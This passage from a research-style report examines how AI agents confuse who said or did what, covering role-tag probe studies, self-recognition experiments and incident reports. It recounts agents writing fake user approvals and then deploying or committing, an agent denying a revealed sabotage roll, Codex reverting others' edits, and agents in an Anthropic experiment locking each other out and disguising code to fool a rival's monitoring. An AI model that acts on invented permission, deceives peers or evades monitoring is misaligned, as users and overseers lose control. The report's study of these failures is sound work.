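It would be a mistake to train such a classifier on real conversations. Text under the user tag also reads like something a user would write, so the classifier could learn the style and ignore the tag. Ye and colleagues avoided this as follows:

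1. They took passages of ordinary web text that were not conversations.
2. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in a different role tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.
3. They ran the model on every copy and recorded its activations for each token, normally using a layer near the middle of the network.
4. They trained a linear classifier, which works from weighted sums of the activations, to predict the tag.

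The five copies contain the same words, so the classifier can tell them apart only by how the tag changes the activations. For a token with activations *h*, the classifier gives a probability for each role. The probability of the reasoning role, *P*(reasoning | *h*), measures how strongly the model treats the token as part of its own reasoning.

The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They changed only the tags, keeping the words the same.

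| Tags on the conversation | Average probability of the reasoning role for the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With the correct tags, the probe worked well, although it had never seen a conversation in training. It gave the user's words a 3% probability of being reasoning and the model's final answers 5%. The results were nearly the same without tags, even though the probe had learned only the effect of tags. Text that sounds like reasoning must therefore move the activations in the same direction as the reasoning tag does. When all the text was under the user tag, the probe gave the reasoning passages only a 2% probability of being the user's words, so style overrode the tag almost completely.

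Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. They took 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages under the tool tag. The probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being a user's words, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. The paper also shows that attackers can exploit this confusion to make models follow instructions they should ignore.

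The evidence has limits. A probe measures what a classifier can read from a model's activations, and the model might still answer correctly if someone asked it directly which tag a passage had. The four models are also much smaller than the largest in use. G. and Lindsey's results show that tags do affect how a model processes text, but a harness designer can't assume that a tag determines who the model treats as the speaker.

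In the invented repository, some harnesses would deliver B's sentence "I put the settings file back the way it was" under the user tag. B is a copy of the orchestrator's model and writes its report in that model's usual style. If the orchestrator's model resembles the four that Ye and colleagues tested, it would represent the sentence more as an assistant's words than as a user's. The orchestrator would then more easily mistake the change for its own action than for the user's decision.

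### Recognising text without tags

Researchers have also given models pieces of text outside any conversation and asked who wrote them. According to the review in Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Cognitive Surgery*, Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that several models could pick out their own summaries without any training for the task. That same year, Laine and colleagues found similar abilities in larger models on harder tests that used continuations of a text. In 2025 Ackerman and Panickssery found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own writing across several kinds of text, while the version without chat training did poorly.

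Much of this success came from tests that showed the model two texts and asked which was its own. Models perform much worse when they see only one text, as an agent reading a message usually does. Zhou and colleagues tested three models of about 8 billion parameters on single texts, and the models' average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%. Guessing would give about 50%.

The models' activations still differed between their own texts and other people's. Zhou and colleagues used labelled examples to build a classifier from these differences, then edited each model's activations to make its answer match the classifier's. Average accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%. Because the classifier decided the answers, the improvement measures how much information the activations contained. It doesn't show that the models could learn to use that information themselves.

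Ardoin and colleagues found an even clearer signal with another linear classifier, which used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B averaged over each text. It ranked the model's news summaries above human ones about 99% of the time, even without the article, a condition in which simple fit had failed. An outside observer with access to the activations can therefore detect something that a model's own answers don't reflect. But a model's text is fairly easy to separate from human journalists' text, and an orchestrator mostly has to separate one model's text from another model's or a copy's.

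*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models from eight developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, could tell which of them had written a text. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to prompts for stories, explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all the texts and named the author of each from a list of the ten. They were right 10.3% of the time on one set and 10.9% on the other, compared with 10% for random guessing.

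Only four or five of the models, depending on the length of the texts, ever named themselves as the author. On the longer texts, 97.7% of all guesses went to a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated good prose with those two families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the mistaken grounds that OpenAI had not yet released it.

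A simpler question did not help. When asked only whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82% accuracy on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

These results conflict less than they seem to. A model's activations differ between its own text and other text, and training or careful prompting can make use of that difference. But a model simply asked "did I write this?" tends to rely on its assumptions about itself and other models. Bai and colleagues tested models from 2025. Wang and colleagues later found higher detection rates for Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that some newer models do better, at least inside a conversation.

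### Words a model made up and words it read

A single word has almost no style, so a test with single words removes most of the cues described so far, and the model has to rely on where each word came from in the conversation. Psychologists call this ability in people reality monitoring, which means telling whether a memory comes from something perceived or imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave a version of the human test to six openly available models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and the other two were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

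The test used pairs of related words. In half the trials, the model received both words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to generate the second. It then had to report whether it had been given the second word or had generated it, and how confident it was.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked each model about a word's source soon after the word appeared, either in the same turn or a few turns later. All six models correctly identified all of their own words. The researchers explain that this takes no memory, since the word is still in the text beside the question. The perfect score also partly reflects the models' general tendency to claim words as their own. When the steps came in separate turns, Gemma 3 12B claimed about half of the words it had been given.

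Many of the errors on external words happened because a model failed to copy the word and wrote another in its place. Once it has done that, the question of where "the word" came from hardly has a right answer. Gemma 3 12B miscopied the word in 63% of trials when it had to do everything in one turn. When the researchers split the steps over several turns, it miscopied only 10% of the words, but it still had a separate problem with attribution, naming the right source for just 54% of the words it had copied correctly.

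The second experiment introduced a delay. The model first worked through a whole block of 10 or 20 pairs, and answered the questions about sources only afterwards, in the same conversation. Across 4,800 conversations and 72,000 judgements, the earlier result reversed. The averages over all six models were:

| Source of the word | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 38.5% correct | 56.7% correct |
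| External | 76.3% correct | 56.5% correct |

Without feedback, the models labeled most of the words they had made up as not their own. One version of Gemma 3 27B got every question about its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations. People make a milder form of the same error. They tend to remember imagined words as ones they saw, but their overall accuracy on such tests is well above chance.

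Telling the models after each answer whether they were right appears to improve their accuracy on their own words, but their accuracy on external words fell by about as much. There were equal numbers of both kinds, so overall accuracy was about 57% with or without feedback. On average, feedback made the models attribute more words to themselves without making them better at telling which ones were theirs. The models varied widely, however. Llama 3.3 70B separated the two sources reasonably well with or without feedback, while most of the others were close to guessing without it. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B tended to give the opposite of the right answer. After the delay, a model's confidence did not indicate whether it was correct.

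An agent that has just run the tests resembles a model in the first experiment, and an agent asked about the morning's edits resembles one in the second. But it would be rash to apply the 38.5% to current products. The study tested small and medium-sized open models from two families, and much more capable models are now in use. It also used isolated words, whereas an agent's history contains tool calls with arguments and results, which offer far more to reason from. In addition, the study used its software's default maximum context length. If a conversation outgrew that limit, the earliest pairs would no longer have been in the context, and the models would have been guessing about text they couldn't read. It is safer to conclude that a perfect score on recent text doesn't imply a good score on older text, even for the same model and question.

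### Why copies of one model are the hardest case

The studies of self-recognition use the same-weights test of ownership, which counts a text as a model's own if the same model wrote it in any run. A model that passed this test perfectly would recognise every message from A and B as its own writing, but it would be wrong about all of them by the run test. Better recognition of style could therefore make over-claiming more common in a system where every agent is a copy of the same model.

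Wang and colleagues came close to testing this. In their main experiment, each model wrote the inserted text itself, after the researchers asked it to draft an answer that took a given position. The text still differed from the model's ordinary answers, and Opus 4.5 detected 34%, 35% and 9% of the three kinds of insertion. When the researchers showed the model five of its own genuine answers and asked it to imitate them while drafting, detection fell to 6%, 0% and 0%. With the same change, Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection of inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. A subagent's messages need no such imitation, because the same model writes them in the ordinary course of its work.

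A little probability theory shows why no amount of skill would solve the problem. Suppose the orchestrator finds a message *m* and knows that either it or B wrote it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it was the author are

odds after reading *m* = odds before reading *m* × *P*(*m* | orchestrator's context) / *P*(*m* | B's context)

Here each context is the one in which that agent would have written the message. Because the two agents have the same weights, the probabilities can differ only if the contexts do. If B is a fork that has just started and has no instructions of its own yet, the contexts are identical, so the ratio is 1 and the message is no evidence about which agent wrote it. Voice and favourite phrases are no evidence either when the contexts don't affect them.

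The remaining evidence is the message's content. If the message describes an error in a test file that only B has opened, it is much more probable given B's context than given the orchestrator's. To use this, the orchestrator would have to be able to tell what it has and hasn't read, which it may not be able to do after compaction. It also has no direct access to B's context, so it has to estimate what that context contained from the prompt it wrote and the reports it received.

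Developers can deliberately make copies of a model distinguishable. Ardoin and colleagues ran two identical copies of a model and added a different random pattern to each one's activations while it wrote. They then trained a classifier on the model's activations as it read the finished texts, and the classifier could tell which copy had written each one. It scored 99% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 84% for a 1-billion-parameter model on a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. But this method requires access to the activations, which users of commercial models don't have, and it relies on a separate classifier rather than the model to recognise the text. A header that names the sender gives the orchestrator the same information without either requirement, provided that the harness writes the header and the orchestrator knows its own name.

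## Messages credited to the wrong speaker

An agent can over-claim or disown a message, and it can do the same with a side effect. In the invented repository, the four combinations could look like this:

| | Message | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Over-claiming | The orchestrator reads B's "I fixed the failing tests" and takes the sentence for its own | B restores the timeout, and the orchestrator tells the user that it did so itself |
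| Disowning | The orchestrator writes "yes, go ahead and commit" and takes this for the user's reply | The orchestrator raises the timeout, later finds the new value and blames A |

The incidents below belong in the message column. Almost all are anecdotes posted by people who noticed something odd in a transcript. Nobody knows how often these mistakes happen, and the harmless ones probably go unreported.

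### Agents that answered for the user

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes two cases from January 2026. He had let Claude Code work without asking his permission since June 2025. In the first case, he asked it to run a local preview of an article and list the five worst errors. Claude found five bad typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the typos and published the article again.

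In the other case, Claude had searched for cheap flights but missed some routes. It asked Dwyer whether to run the search again or whether the results were enough. Before he could answer, it wrote that they were enough, picked out an $875 fare between Amsterdam and Johannesburg, and added that "I" would check the missing routes by hand. That "I" referred to Dwyer, who had said none of this.

Claude made two errors in the typo case. It acted on its own sentence as if it were an instruction from the user, and when asked directly who had written the sentence, it answered incorrectly even though the conversation was still available to it. The flight case shows only the first error.

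In April, Dwyer collected more examples in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). A Reddit user had seen Claude write "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI processor, and then claim the user had given the order. A programmer called nathell shared a transcript in which Claude asked whether to commit its progress and then treated its own words as approval.

Two people who used Claude Code to monitor training runs saw something similar that spring and reported it in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. Between checks, Claude would send itself a message that began with "Human:". Some of these messages contained instructions to change how it monitored the runs, and Claude followed them. One of the two examples came from Claude Opus 4.6 and the other from Opus 4.7.

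A reader of that post added a case from late March. Claude Opus 4.6 had asked whether to commit some work and update the project's instruction file. The harness then sent a notice that a subagent had finished an experiment. Claude immediately wrote "Yes, please commit", added a detailed request about the instruction file, and started reading a file. The user interrupted to say they hadn't typed that. Claude agreed that the message wasn't the user's and said it would disregard it. This was better than its response to Dwyer, but Claude still called the message "strange" and didn't say it had written the message itself.

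### Agents that did not recognise their own messages

The AI Village is a long-running experiment by AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do. Its agents are built on models from several companies. Each has a computer and a memory file, and they share a group chat. They have no fixed orchestrator, but as peers they rely on each other's reports much as an orchestrator relies on a subagent's. The memory file lets an agent continue from day to day, much as compaction does for an agent in Claude Code, so the messages it sent the day before still count as its own.

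In August 2026, one of these agents failed to recognise messages it had sent the day before. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by an outside observer, floomf2653, reconstructs what happened from the Village's time-stamped recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on Manifold, a prediction market, and the loan was nearly due. On 6 August a Manifold user asked Claude Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send everything it had to the lender. Opus 4.5 passed this on in the agents' chat and to another user, aydi. Opus 4.6 refused. Opus 4.5 reported the refusal to two of the people involved but forgot to tell aydi, so its conversation with aydi ended with the demand for payment.

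That afternoon GLM-5.2, an agent responsible for the others' well-being, began describing the requests for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign, and this description entered the agents' memories. The next morning, Opus 4.5 reread its conversation with aydi and saw that it had apparently sided with the campaign. "I don't remember sending those specific messages," it reasoned, and concluded that someone had impersonated it.

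GLM-5.2 accepted this, and a post that three of the agents drafted listed the impersonation as the 66th instance of a pattern of manipulation. The agents had some reason to suspect an intruder, because someone had broken into Opus 4.6's Manifold account the day before. But the recordings show that Opus 4.5 sent the messages. floomf2653's explanation of why it failed to recognise them is an interpretation, though a plausible one.

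The other Village case is harder to interpret. In March 2026, the agents played a game of sabotage while building a computer game together. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* gives the rules. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a die. Any agent that rolled a one had to slip a reference to eggs into the code without the others noticing. If the others caught that agent, they could vote it out for the day.

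In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in a routine progress update that it had rolled a one. Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Sonnet denied having revealed anything. Opus 4.6 then produced the time-stamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat: "Internal memory ≠ chat messages."

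The denial was false, but Sonnet may have known that. A saboteur wins by avoiding detection, so even an agent that remembered posting the message would have had a reason to deny it. Sonnet's private reasoning from that day might show whether it knew, but Kozobarich doesn't report it. An honest mistake is also plausible. If Sonnet found the die roll in its memory file but no record of posting it, it could easily conclude that the others had somehow seen its notes. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a profile written by another model, describes Sonnet as repeatedly trusting memory notes that turn out to be false.

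By the end of the day, one confident denial had made the group lose confidence in an accurate record, which is worrying on either reading. Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt the logs. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

### What a memory summary leaves out

According to Kozobarich, the Village's harness starts each session by giving the agent its identity, its goal, recent chat messages, its memory file and a limited history of its work on the computer. The agent then takes one action at a time. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to the memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. Opus 4.5 described the result well: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

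Such a summary tends to drop details like a message to one user among several. On 7 August, Opus 4.5 remembered the pressure campaign but apparently not passing on the demand itself. When it reread its messages, it could compare them only with its memory, and they didn't match. Its mistake was to treat that memory as complete. An agent that does this will disown anything its summary left out, especially if the rest of the summary makes the missing item look suspicious.

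An action log would have shown who sent the messages. Kozobarich reports that agents often check their logs when something in the current session seems wrong. After several rounds of summarising, though, only the conclusion remains, and the agent accepts it as fact.

Summaries in coding products have a related weakness. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped a command for taking too long, a compaction summary could record the partial output as a confirmed result, which later sessions then relied on. The paper concerns command output, but an invented "yes, go ahead" could presumably pass through compaction in the same way. The summary would then record that the user had approved the deployment, and even a careful reader would have no reason to doubt it.

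### Taking over someone else's words

*The best lack all conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes a day in November 2025 when both kinds of error occurred. Davis had left a comment about gullibility on Opus 4.5's blog. Opus 4.5 replied, and at 10:29 it told the other agents that it had. At 10:41, Sonnet 4.5 announced in the same chat that Davis had asked a question on Sonnet 4.5's blog, introducing the claim with "As I mentioned earlier". Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned this earlier and had mistaken both Opus 4.5's message and its blog for its own.

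Sonnet searched only its own four posts, found no comment from Davis, and at 10:54 warned the others that the comment didn't seem to exist. Opus 4.5 then doubted that it had ever replied. It checked, misread the blog's confusing interface, and decided that it had hallucinated its reply. After posting a new reply, it found both on the page. It still wrote an article about its supposed hallucination, in which it attributed the original reply to "an earlier version of me". It withdrew the claim at about noon, after a reader corrected it.

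Sonnet claimed too much, which led Opus 4.5 to disown its own work. A third agent, Claude Opus 4.1, confused itself with Opus 4.5 and wrote its own article in response to Davis's comment. Davis suggests that the Claude models can't reliably use a version number to tell which of them did something. Unlike in the sabotage case, nobody had an obvious motive to lie, and the comments were on a public page.

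*XYEval* (2026) reports the one measurement related to over-claiming. It gave agents tasks in which the user's request included misleading advice. A language model judged whether the agents attributed ideas to the user ("The user suggested") or to themselves ("I think"). First-person attribution more than doubled when the misleading advice was present. In some transcripts, agents presented the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis.

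This isn't necessarily a mistake about authorship, since a person who accepts a colleague's diagnosis may also say "I think the cache is the problem" while knowing whose idea it was. To measure over-claiming directly, the researchers would have had to ask the agents where the idea came from. But if B repeats the orchestrator's wrong guess as its own finding, the orchestrator may still take the report as independent support for the guess.

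### Reports that have not arrived

An orchestrator could also write a subagent's report itself before the real one arrives, then treat the invented report as the subagent's message. The evidence that this happens is thin. claude-code-den (2026), an account that posts as an AI agent, calls it a distinct failure and describes an explicit rule against it in its own instructions. Under that rule, if the user asks about a subagent that hasn't reported, the orchestrator must answer that the subagent is still running and must not guess. The post gives no example of an orchestrator breaking the rule. The rule suggests that its developers saw or expected the problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

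User reports about missing tool results are slightly stronger evidence. yurukusa (2026), who maintains a set of safety add-ons for Claude Code, links several of them to a common cause. When the harness cancels a batch of parallel tool calls, it leaves their results blank, and the model sometimes invents them. A subagent's late report leaves a similar gap.

Subagents can also claim to have sent messages they never sent. Claude Fast's *Your Claude Code Subagent Said It Was Done. It Wasn't* describes an agent that said it had delivered its report through the messaging tool, although the transcript contained no such call. Claude Fast sells a kit meant to prevent this kind of failure and did not publish the transcript.

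### Harness or model

People who have seen invented user messages disagree about whether the harness or the model is at fault. There are four main explanations, each of which predicts something different:

| Explanation | Observation that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The harness puts the user tag on text that the model wrote | The raw request to the model contains its own words in an item tagged "user" |
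| The model writes the user's turn | The model's raw output contains the user's supposed reply |
| Role tags lose force as the context grows | The same exchange goes wrong more often after more preceding text |
| Messages from background agents disturb the order of turns | The error disappears when someone replays the session without the message |

Screenshots don't show the raw requests and outputs, so they can't fully separate these explanations.

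**Mislabelling by the harness.** Dwyer assumed that Claude Code was labelling the model's internal reasoning as the user's words, which would explain why Claude was so sure that Dwyer had spoken. Harnesses do make labelling errors. In April 2026 Anthropic fixed a fault in which messages that a user typed while viewing a subagent were "misattributed to the parent AI". By mid-June it had fixed another, in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input.

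Even when nothing has malfunctioned, the user tag does not reliably show that a human wrote a message. sg4tech's *F 002 claude user role is not human* (2026) examined one person's Claude Code history and found that 86.7% of the events tagged as user were not plausibly human input.

But none of these faults puts the model's own prose under the user's tag, as Dwyer's explanation requires. The invented messages also don't read like reasoning. A model thinking privately about flights would be unlikely to thank itself and promise to check the other routes by hand. And in the excerpt from late March, the terminal shows "Yes, please commit" with the same bullet as Claude's other messages and the user's real reply with a different mark, so at least the display code labeled the message correctly.

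A different harness fault may have made some sessions worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a change on 26 March meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug caused the clearing to repeat on every later turn, which Anthropic blames for forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Losing its reasoning could also make it harder for a model to recognise its own plans. But the change came two months after Dwyer's cases, so it can't explain those.

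A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, including what users write. After a question such as "Shall I commit this?", the most likely continuation is often "Yes, please". Chat training teaches the model to stop and let the user answer, but this can fail, and the model may then write the user's reply itself.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Cursor, another coding tool. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), a user reported that a message they hadn't sent, choosing option B, had appeared in a session with Claude Opus 4.7. It carried a date and the tags that Cursor puts around users' words. Cursor's support staff confirmed two bugs. The program sometimes prompted the model to continue a complete reply as if it had been interrupted, and the model sometimes repeated the tags from its prompt in its output, where they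 could look like a real message from the user.

The same thing happens in a different company's harness, which supports the view that the model writes the words. People also reported similar mix-ups with other models, including on ChatGPT's website, and these reports led several of Dwyer's readers to question his explanation.

For the misattribution to occur, the model must also treat the message as the user's after writing it. As noted earlier, models infer a speaker partly from style, and Ye and colleagues found that explicit statements about who is speaking can also influence them. They inserted commands into web pages along with statements such as "The following text is from the user". The models' activations shifted towards representing the commands as the user's, and attacks that produced more of this confusion succeeded more often. A message that opens with "Human:" contains a similar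 statement, although in these incidents the model wrote it and no attacker was involved.

Dwyer added a note that the mix-ups seem to happen as a conversation approaches the limit of the context window. This is an impression from readers' reports, and nobody in the discussion measured it. Monitoring loops do produce long contexts, but they are also repetitive and run for hours without a human, and either could be the real cause. Testing this would require running the same exchange at several context lengths. Small models were less accurate when they had to remember the source of a word after a delay, which makes the idea plausible, but that test involved no invented turns.

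In the late-March case, Claude asked a question, a subagent's completion notice arrived, and Claude answered its own question. nathell described the same thing, with several background commands finishing between the question and the invented answer.

The order of events suggests how this happens. When an agent asks the user a question, the loop normally stops until the user replies, but a background notice restarts it early. The harness then sends the model a conversation in which the notice appears where the user's answer should be and the question is still open. The model has to write something, and an answer to the question is likely. Cursor's mistaken instruction to continue would have a similar effect, because it also restarts the model when no human has spoken.

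So the harness and the model probably both contribute to many of these cases. The harness creates a turn that the user didn't start, and the model fills it with words it attributes to the user. This explanation doesn't fit every case. Dwyer suspected that Claude had begun to use more subagents, but he reported no notice before either of his incidents, and in the typo case Claude hadn't asked a question.

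A reader of the post about monitoring loops raised a more worrying possibility, that models might learn to invent permission for actions they are inclined to take. An agent that imagines a user telling it to skip a test no longer has to choose between obeying and taking the shortcut. The known cases appear to fit, since Claude gave itself permission to publish, commit, destroy a resource and stop work early. But Dwyer points out that people may notice the problem only when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad, and an invented instruction to work more carefully would attract little attention.

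### What the developers changed

By early July 2026, Anthropic had changed Claude Code's background notices to state that no human input had occurred. Its release notes give the purpose as "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". This is Anthropic's clearest acknowledgement that such approvals occur, and it supports the view that background notices are involved. The change is meant to stop the agent from acting on an invented approval, but the model might still write one. Anthropic's June fix for scheduled tasks instead classes their messages as notifications. In Claude Code's automatic mode, these can no longer approve a pending action, even if the model attributes them to the user.

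OpenAI's Codex developers made a similar change when they added notices that tell the main agent when a subagent has finished. According to the description of *feat: sub-agent injection*, they also changed the prompt to keep the model from getting confused. Cursor later reported its mistaken instructions to continue had become much less common, but it was still working on the invented user messages and gave no date for a fix.

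## Changes to shared files and systems credited to the wrong agent

If an agent credits a message to the wrong speaker, someone can still look up the message's role tag in the transcript, but a changed file has no such tag. When the orchestrator opens `settings.yaml` and finds the value 30, it sees the result of an edit but not the edit itself. The operating system records the file's owner, but the harness normally runs every agent's commands under the user's account, so files written by the user and by all three agents show the same owner. Git records an author only for committed changes.

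An agent also learns of a side effect only if it checks for it. B's report appears in the orchestrator's context automatically, but B's edits to files do not. If B changes the timeout, the orchestrator could spend an hour tuning the service on the assumption that it is still 60 seconds.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* examines 1,062 traces of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code working with subagents enabled, and reports 804 coordination failures. A third of these (267) involved shared files or a shared environment. In one Claude Code run, two subagents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their test data, and one of them unknowingly continued with the other's data. In another case, a subagent replaced the computer's copy of git, and later commands used the altered program. The paper counts collisions but does not record whom the agents blamed, so its figures show only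 how often agents could have misattributed a change.

Users change files too. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of the real coding sessions they analysed. They then simulated a user whose edits conflicted with an agent's repair of the same code. When the agent got no message about the edits, the share of tasks solved fell for all four models in this test, by 1.0 to 9.5 percentage points. Adding a message that attributed the edit to the user helped only one of the four, and the others did slightly worse than with the silent edit, so an agent that knows who made a change still has to work out whether the change is right. Small edits that didn't conflict with the repair made almost no difference on average.

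Agents can also mishandle changes that they correctly attribute to someone else. In a 2025 forum post, *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a user complained that Codex reverted any file that someone else changed while it was working and called this "clean up". If the account is accurate, Codex treated the fact that it hadn't made the changes as a reason to undo them.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* includes a more careful response. An agent was trying to speed up the training of a small language model when it noticed that the code had changed unexpectedly. It reasoned that a subagent "may have edited the shared working directory", and later told new subagents to analyse the work without editing files. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, identify the agent's model as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new instruction was sensible even if the guess was wrong,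 because it left fewer likely causes for any later change.

### Comparing what one expected with what happened

People rarely need a record to know that they have just switched on a light. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, describe the usual explanation, called the comparator model:

1. The person has a goal, such as having the light on.
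2. The brain works out a movement that should achieve it and sends the command to the muscles.
3. A copy of the command goes to another process, which predicts what the person will perceive.
4. The brain compares the prediction with what the person actually perceives. A match produces the sense of having done it, and a mismatch weakens that sense.

To support this model, the 2026 review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* cites experiments in which delayed or distorted feedback made people feel less responsible for a result.

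An agent has rough equivalents of these parts. Its instructions contain the goal, and its context holds an exact copy of each command as a tool call. The model can predict the result, and the harness returns the actual result attached to the call. If the orchestrator sets the timeout to 60 and the tool confirms the edit, the orchestrator has good reason to conclude "I did that".

The orchestrator has no link between a command and what it observes much later. When it rereads `settings.yaml` after an hour, the contents arrive as the result of the read command, not of the edit that produced them. If it finds 30 where it expected 60, the value must have changed after the last edit it knows about. The mismatch is the same whether agent B changed the value, the user did, or the orchestrator did so itself before a compaction.

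Schreiner and colleagues doubt that people rely on predictions at all. In two experiments with 16 participants each, people aimed a pen at a target on a screen while a cover hid their arms. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the researchers sometimes showed the wrong colour. If the comparator model were right, people who missed should have felt more responsible for a truthful red than for a false green. Instead, people felt more responsible when the target turned green, whether they had hit or missed. The researchers conclude that the feeling depends on whether the result matches the goal. They also cite a study in which typists accepted responsibility for errors that someone had secretly inserted.

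An agent in a shared repository can't reliably identify its own changes by checking which results match its goals. B wants the tests to pass, so it would take credit if A's work made them pass. The orchestrator wants a timeout of 60, so it would deny setting it to 30 even if it had restored that value itself. Some models already seem to have this tendency, since GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim coding work that had succeeded.

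Other theories give reasoning a larger role. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* describes Wegner and Wheatley's proposal that people infer that an action was theirs, partly from having had an earlier intention that fits it. According to *The Forward Model*, comparing predictions with results may explain the immediate feeling of agency, but a person's considered judgement also draws on context and beliefs. An AI agent deciding whether it made an hour-old edit has to rely on considered judgement.

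Delegation further separates the feeling of agency from the judgement of it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) found that people who gave a computer an instruction had no immediate feeling of agency over the final outcome. When asked, however, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. By that standard, an orchestrator that told B to "set the timeout to 30" would have a better claim to have caused the change than one that told B to "fix the failing tests".

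### What a missing record proves

Suppose the orchestrator searches its context and finds its edit from 30 to 60, but no edit back to 30. Before searching, it thought there was a 40% chance that it had restored the value itself, a 40% chance that a subagent had, and a 20% chance that the user had. How much should the lack of a record change these estimates?

Let *d* be the probability that compaction has dropped the record of such an edit. If the orchestrator made the edit, it would find no record with probability *d*. If anyone else made it, the orchestrator would certainly find none. By Bayes' rule,

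*P*(I did it | no record) = 0.4*d* / (0.4*d* + 0.6)

| Share of the orchestrator's actions that compaction dropped | The orchestrator did it | A subagent did it | The user did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 55.6% | 27.8% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 20.8% |
| All | 40% | 40% | 20% |

An orchestrator that finds no record of changing a file can conclude that it didn't change the file only if compaction has dropped none of its actions. If compaction has dropped 90% of them, the lack of a record is almost no evidence that the orchestrator didn't make the change.

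In practice an agent doesn't know *d*. A summary in its context may show that compaction has happened, but it doesn't list what was left out. The risk for this edit may also be higher than average, since a summary seems more likely to preserve "timeout raised to 60 seconds" than a quick undo during debugging.

The orchestrator could ask A and B, but they may have forgotten too. Suppose both honestly deny making the change, and there is a 30% chance that compaction would have hidden the edit from the subagent responsible. If *d* is also 30% for the orchestrator, the three possibilities have weights of 0.12, 0.12 and 0.20. This gives the orchestrator a 27% chance of being responsible, the subagents together 27%, and the user 45%. The user is now the most likely source only because the agents can't remember making the change.

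An agent can check the repository to see what work is complete, but it can tell who did the work only if the history records which agent made each change. In a forum post titled *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*, a Codex user describes the agent losing track of completed work after a compaction, then recovering once told to review the files and history.

### Three agents and one backend

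In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with agents whose jobs were incompatible, unlike those of the agents in the invented repository. In each episode, three copies of one model ran in Claude Code on separate virtual machines. Each had to rewrite the same Python backend, which was on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

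All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing their work. They were right that other agents were responsible, but those agents were only following their own instructions. A changed file contains little evidence of who changed it and usually even less of why.

The assumption then became true, as agents locked one another out of the machine, shut down one another's programs, and in some cases disguised their own code as another agent's. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program look like a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would accept it. The rival would then over-claim, treating a program it hadn't started as its own. A program's name can therefore mislead agents about who started it.

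Some episodes ended when one agent shut the others out by force, when all but one agent gave up, or when the agents reached a truce. Others never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Agents reached truces when they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions. They apologised in notes or commit messages, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent correctly identified its own part in the damage, writing that it had "behaved badly" and that its peers had acted with integrity.

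In some Mythos 5 episodes that reached a truce, one agent had first locked the others out and later undone the lockout. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but it built the conflict into every episode. The results don't measure how often agents fight when an orchestrator has given them compatible tasks.

### Many agents in one codebase

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game together. In an early version, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop". An agent that finds a branch with exactly the name it would have chosen may well conclude that it created the branch, even though 17 other agents would have the same reason to claim it.

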